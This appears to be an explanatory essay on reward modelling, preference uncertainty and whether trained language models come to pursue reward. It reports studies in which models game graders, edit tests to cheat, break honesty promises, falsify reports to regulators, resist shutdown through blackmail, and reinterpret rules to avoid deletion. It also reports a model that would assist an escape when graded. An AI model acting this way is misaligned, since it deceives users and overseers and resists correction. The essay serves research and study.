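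Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's dataset, in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They withheld the labels showing which standard applied to each pair. In the version with bell curves, the answers explained 89% of the variation in value when the model was trained only on helpfulness judgments and 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness judgments. The figure fell to 53% when the model was trained on both, so the method had detected the conflict between the standards without the labels.

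They then used pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules. In each pair, one response was safe and the other harmful. The cautious versions below scored each response near the bottom of its range, at the value it had only a 1% chance of falling below:

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
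| Bell curves, by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curves, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of values, by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of values, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Estimating a distribution and then using only its mean made the results worse. The improvement came from the cautious scoring. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models' choices and didn't train a chatbot with the models.

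The same caution would make the chatbot give everyone the bland answer instead of the joking one. Caution is sensible when an answer is helpful by one standard and dangerous by another, but with a matter of taste it deprives half the users of the answer they prefer. The chatbot would do better if it could find out which kind of user it was talking to. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) finds that many existing methods for this need to know which rater made each comparison, or do not adapt to new users.

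Comparisons alone also cannot fully determine the distributions, because doubling every μ and σ in the formula above leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds coarse quality labels to help. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more broadly that no method can always recover how answers rank by people's average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. When people chose between two plans for a park, for example, most preferred the one with the lower average rating.

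A bell curve also misrepresents a divided population, because it puts most of the probability in the middle, even if nobody's view lies there. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that people's ratings often fall into separate clusters. Its reward model can produce distributions with several peaks, and does so more often for answers on which raters disagree. But a spread in the ratings doesn't prove that people have opposing values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some raters have no settled preference until somebody asks them to choose, in which case their choices are weak evidence of what they want.

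### What reaches the deployed model

Most of these methods use the distribution during training and then leave it behind:

| Method | Use of the distribution | What the deployed system keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty during reinforcement learning | To lower the reward for doubtful answers | A policy shaped by the penalized score, without the distribution |
| Penalty when choosing the best of several answers | To select an answer | The distribution itself, if the system makes this choice for every user |
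| Choice of comparisons | To decide what to ask raters | A policy trained on more informative data |
| Distributional preference learning | To find conflicts in the data or score answers cautiously | No distribution, unless the reward model also selects answers for users |

Even Asghari and colleagues' 100 pairs of networks only chose the questions. A separate point estimate supplied the reward that trained the policy.

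These experiments don't show whether any leading laboratory has used such a method in a released model. Google DeepMind researchers ran several of them, but as research, with simulated raters or automatic judges. Some developers avoid reward models where a program can check the answers, as DeepSeek did. A further reason to avoid them, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), is that a reward model's noise could dominate the training signal.

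Another method averages the parameters of several reward models into a single model. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists this among the ways to make scores more reliable on unfamiliar answers. The combined model gives only one score, so a laboratory could get part of an ensemble's benefit but would have no measure of disagreement between the models.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how companies handle disagreement between raters. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. Some data has become more open, however. The HelpSteer2 dataset at first gave only the average of several people's ratings for each answer, but an update added the individual ratings, which a reward model needs to learn directly how much people disagree.

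## What the trained models themselves pursue

Most methods for handling uncertainty about preferences are used only during training, and users interact only with the finished model. Dewey's argument that reinforcement learning yields only reward maximizers applies to agents that plan by predicting their own rewards. A chatbot receives no reward while it talks to a user, and it isn't designed to seek one. Whether it pursues reward anyway depends on how training shaped its network.

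### How reward shapes a network

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reward usually doesn't become a trained agent's main goal. In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. The training algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't thinking about reward at the time, the algorithm can't strengthen thoughts about reward. The robot may later learn what the button does, but by then it wants to put away trash. It has no reason to seize the button, because pressing it would only make the robot more likely to press buttons.

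One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replied that it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training equally favors seeking reward, the object and red things. He added that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that mainly try to maximize it.

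Turner pointed out that the theorems guaranteeing that a reinforcement-learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward rely on conditions that don't hold outside simple settings. For example, they require the agent to try every possible action, and a real agent that did this would soon destroy itself. He accepted that AIXI would seek reward, since it is defined to do so, but doubted that real trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve. His disagreement with Dewey is therefore mainly about whether the theory of ideal agents describes trained networks.

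Turner also mentioned two complications. Training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward on all of them, while strengthening each skill on only a few. And he hadn't yet analyzed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Leading chatbots are now trained on many different tasks, starting from a pretrained model.

### When thoughts about reward can spread

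The Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population, makes Turner's argument more precise. Suppose that a share *p* of a model's outputs has some trait, and that training increases each output's frequency in proportion to its reward. The share then changes by

$$\Delta p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(r_1-r_0)}{\bar r}$$

Here *r*₁ is the average reward of outputs with the trait, *r*₀ is the average for outputs without it, and *r̄* is the average for all outputs. Suppose that in 20% of its attempts at a programming task, a model thinks about how the grader will check its work. If these attempts succeed 80% of the time and the others 50%, the average success rate is 56%, so one round of training raises the share of attempts with such thinking from 20% to about 29%.

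*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on a small simulated policy. The reward depended only on each action's quality, but the actions also had a second trait correlated with quality. This trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, however well it would have been rewarded.

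Turner's trash robot is in that last situation, because *p* is zero for thoughts about reward. A language model trains on text about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so its *p* probably starts above zero. The AI safety group Redwood Research similarly says that training favors a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern causes behavior that gets it selected, and that the result also depends on how likely the pattern was at the start.

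In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood set out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

Varied training can favor reward-seeking over specialized skills. Suppose a model makes 10,000 practice attempts. If they are split evenly among 10 kinds of task, each specialized skill is trained on 1,000 attempts, but with 1,000 kinds of task it is trained on only 10. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can benefit from all 10,000 attempts in both cases. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a toy model of this effect, found that reward-seeking could dominate after training even if it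 was very rare at first, as long as the training was varied enough.

But trying to do what the user asked is also useful on every task. Training on varied tasks favors general strategies over narrow skills, and doesn't by itself favor pleasing the grader over helping the user. Those two strategies earn different rewards only when the grader makes mistakes or rewards something the user doesn't want.

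### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore made models believe that the grader rewarded something other than what users wanted. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

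They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and research papers. One copy learned that the grader favors list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The measure of reward-seeking is

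$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users want not-}f)-R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{users want } f)$$

where *R* is the share of answers with feature *f*. If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A general fondness for comprehensions would raise both numbers and cancel out.

The researchers needed the parties' wishes to conflict because models otherwise tended to assume that everyone agreed. In early tests, they had told a model only what one party wanted. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started writing comprehensions.

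To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one to please its users, one its grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified all three. On three other tests, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader, as the original model had.

They then applied the method to four saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from successive stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the gap changed little. The models had therefore become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to authorities in general.

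A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, although it couldn't finish its task without the tool:

| What the documents taught the model | Early version breaks the promise | Late version breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

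In both rows, the late version usually did what the grader wanted and the opposite of what the leadership wanted. Its honesty in the second row therefore doesn't show that it valued honesty. A similar difference appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

Some of the models' written reasoning also suggested this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a case in which a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

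Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood had trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Both had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. The cheating raised the average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The invented documents didn't mention this kind of cheating, so the models had probably learned something broader than how to edit tests.

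### How far the evidence supports Dewey

These results count against the view that reward only shapes a network and never becomes something the network acts on, but they don't show that reward is the models' main goal. Turner asked whether an agent would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward, whereas most of the tests concerned style, such as which quotation marks to use. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish between a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding further changes to its goals. The model's written reasoning may not settle this. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that reasoned at length about what its testers wanted it to think, so much so that its words would support almost any interpretation.

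The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The tested versions had no safety training, so they differ from the model OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026), a LessWrong post, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but did not replicate the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs effectively. Højmark and colleagues had warned that their method couldn't easily distinguish between these explanations in a new model.

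An experiment at Anthropic suggests that reward-seeking can be confined to certain situations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, and it became good at cheating on tests. Like ordinary Claude, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, but it would do such things if the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

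Astral Codex Ten also reports that the writer Nostalgebraist distinguishes a model's reflexes from its pursuit of goals. A chatbot may keep writing in a clickbait style after its user has objected a hundred times, presumably because some rater once liked that style. If the chatbot were trying to please the user, it would stop. Turner's account predicts this kind of habit, which doesn't require a goal.

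Dewey was right that training on rewards can produce a system that pursues them against its developers' wishes, but wrong to treat this as the only possible result. Trained networks seek reward to varying degrees, and this tendency can increase during training and depends on the situation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward on the current task is only one of several similar things a model might come to pursue, and that the risks depend on which one it pursues.

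### Asking what the user means

Dewey's courier phones its owner because it calculates that the answer is worth the delay. Chatbots don't seem to make this calculation reliably. REVOIR is a system that does, and in its tests, longer reasoning led ordinary models to ask fewer questions. The model trained to ask many questions satisfied fewer preferences than REVOIR did, so asking often doesn't show that a model asks when an answer would help.

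Training on human comparisons can discourage useful questions. Suppose a user asks how often to water tomatoes without saying whether they grow in the ground or in pots, and 60% of people who ask this mean the ground. Advice for the right kind of tomato is worth 1 and advice for the wrong kind is worth 0. Asking first always leads to the right advice, but the delay lowers its value to 0.9:

| Reply | Value if the user means the ground (60%) | Value if the user means pots (40%) | Average value | Share of people who prefer it |
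|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice for the ground | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| A question first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 40% |

A reward model trained on these people's choices would score the guess higher, even though asking is worth more on average. As with the two plans for a park, most people slightly prefer one option, here the guess, and the rest strongly prefer the other. With these values, a value learner would ask unless it was more than 90% sure what the user meant, while the reward model would score the guess higher once more than half the raters shared the guessed meaning. Raters who judge only the first reply may favor the guess even more, since a question contains no advice.

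Developers could avoid this by rewarding the outcome of the whole conversation, as Laidlaw and colleagues proposed for assistance games. They can also reward caution directly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI researchers added a small share of realistic conversations to a model's reinforcement learning to encourage traits such as truthfulness, willingness to accept correction, and awareness of the limits of its knowledge. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, but these measured things such as deception, flattery and reward hacking, so the result doesn't show whether the model got better at asking when it should.

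### Deference as a written rule

In the off-switch game, a machine lets people stop it because it isn't sure what they want. AI companies increasingly write down how their models should behave toward the people who oversee them. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, requires its models to accept shutdown. The Decoder describes Anthropic's constitution for Claude as a document of values that serves as the top-level guide for the model's training and behavior. Anthropic wants Claude to understand why it should behave in certain ways, and doesn't rely only on examples of the right behavior.

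A rule that a machine must accept shutdown applies however certain the machine is. Suppose a machine is 99% sure that its plan is right, and the person at the switch makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. If the possible gain and loss are equal, the machine in the off-switch game will go ahead without waiting for permission, but one that follows Microsoft's rule will still accept shutdown. The rule therefore covers the case that worried Yudkowsky, in which a machine has finished learning and is confident of the wrong goal. But the machine will also stop when it is right and the person is mistaken, so the rule has to specify who may give the order.

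Developers must also get the rule into the network, and examples alone may not do this. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program. They trained two identical models on the same statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they trained one model on documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. The first model then took more pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion. The cheese examples fitted both explanations, just as Yudkowsky's photographs of smiles fitted more than one rule, and the documents determined how each model extended the examples to new cases.

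Li's team used the same technique in tests where an AI agent learned that it was about to be shut down and could resist, for instance through blackmail. They compared it with deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to reason about its written rules:

| Model | Harmful behavior before | After deliberative alignment | After reading explanations of the rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
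| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |

Models that had learned only a list of rules tended to reinterpret them. One argument was that a rule told the model to prevent irreversible actions, and deleting it would be irreversible. Models that had also learned the reasons for the rules were more likely to accept shutdown and human oversight. The team tested only this kind of misbehavior and didn't check whether the effect would persist through reinforcement learning.

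That gap matters because o3 became more sensitive to its grader during reinforcement learning. A reward-seeking model would accept shutdown in a test if it believed the grader rewarded acceptance, but might not accept it elsewhere. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results. Engineers could verify Carey's small shutdown module separately, but they could not do the same for a rule that a language model learns in training, because that rule is part of the same network as everything else the model has learned.

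### Whether trained caution continues the 2011 idea

Such caution can be seen as a survival of Dewey's idea, partly because it has a similar purpose. A company that requires its model to accept shutdown allows for the possibility that it has trained the model to pursue the wrong goal. The company, rather than the model, is uncertain about the goal, but people can still correct a mistake.

The model may also represent some uncertainty of its own. To reply well to an ambiguous request, it has to consider several possible meanings, and REVOIR gets its list of possible meanings from an ordinary language model. AssistanceZero's network learned to estimate a distribution over building plans without explicitly applying Bayes' rule. A chatbot may therefore have something comparable to Dewey's formula even if no such formula appears in its code.

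The case against is that a model can easily behave cautiously without being uncertain. A chatbot that ends every tenth answer with a question looks cautious, but a program could do the same by counting answers. A model that was weighing possible goals should ask more often when two meanings are about equally likely, and less often when a wrong guess would be easy to fix. Few chatbot raters would notice whether it did, because each sees only a handful of answers.

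A chatbot is also usually uncertain about less than Dewey's agent, which could be uncertain about both the facts and whether its standards were right. A chatbot can learn from the user's reply which tomatoes they are growing, but its standards for good advice come from training, and the reply is not evidence about whether those standards are right.

Asking questions based on the evidence about what people want more plausibly descends from the value learner than a shutdown rule does, even if the model learned to ask from rewards. A shutdown rule is closer to an alternative to value learning, because it has to work even when the model has no doubt about what people want.
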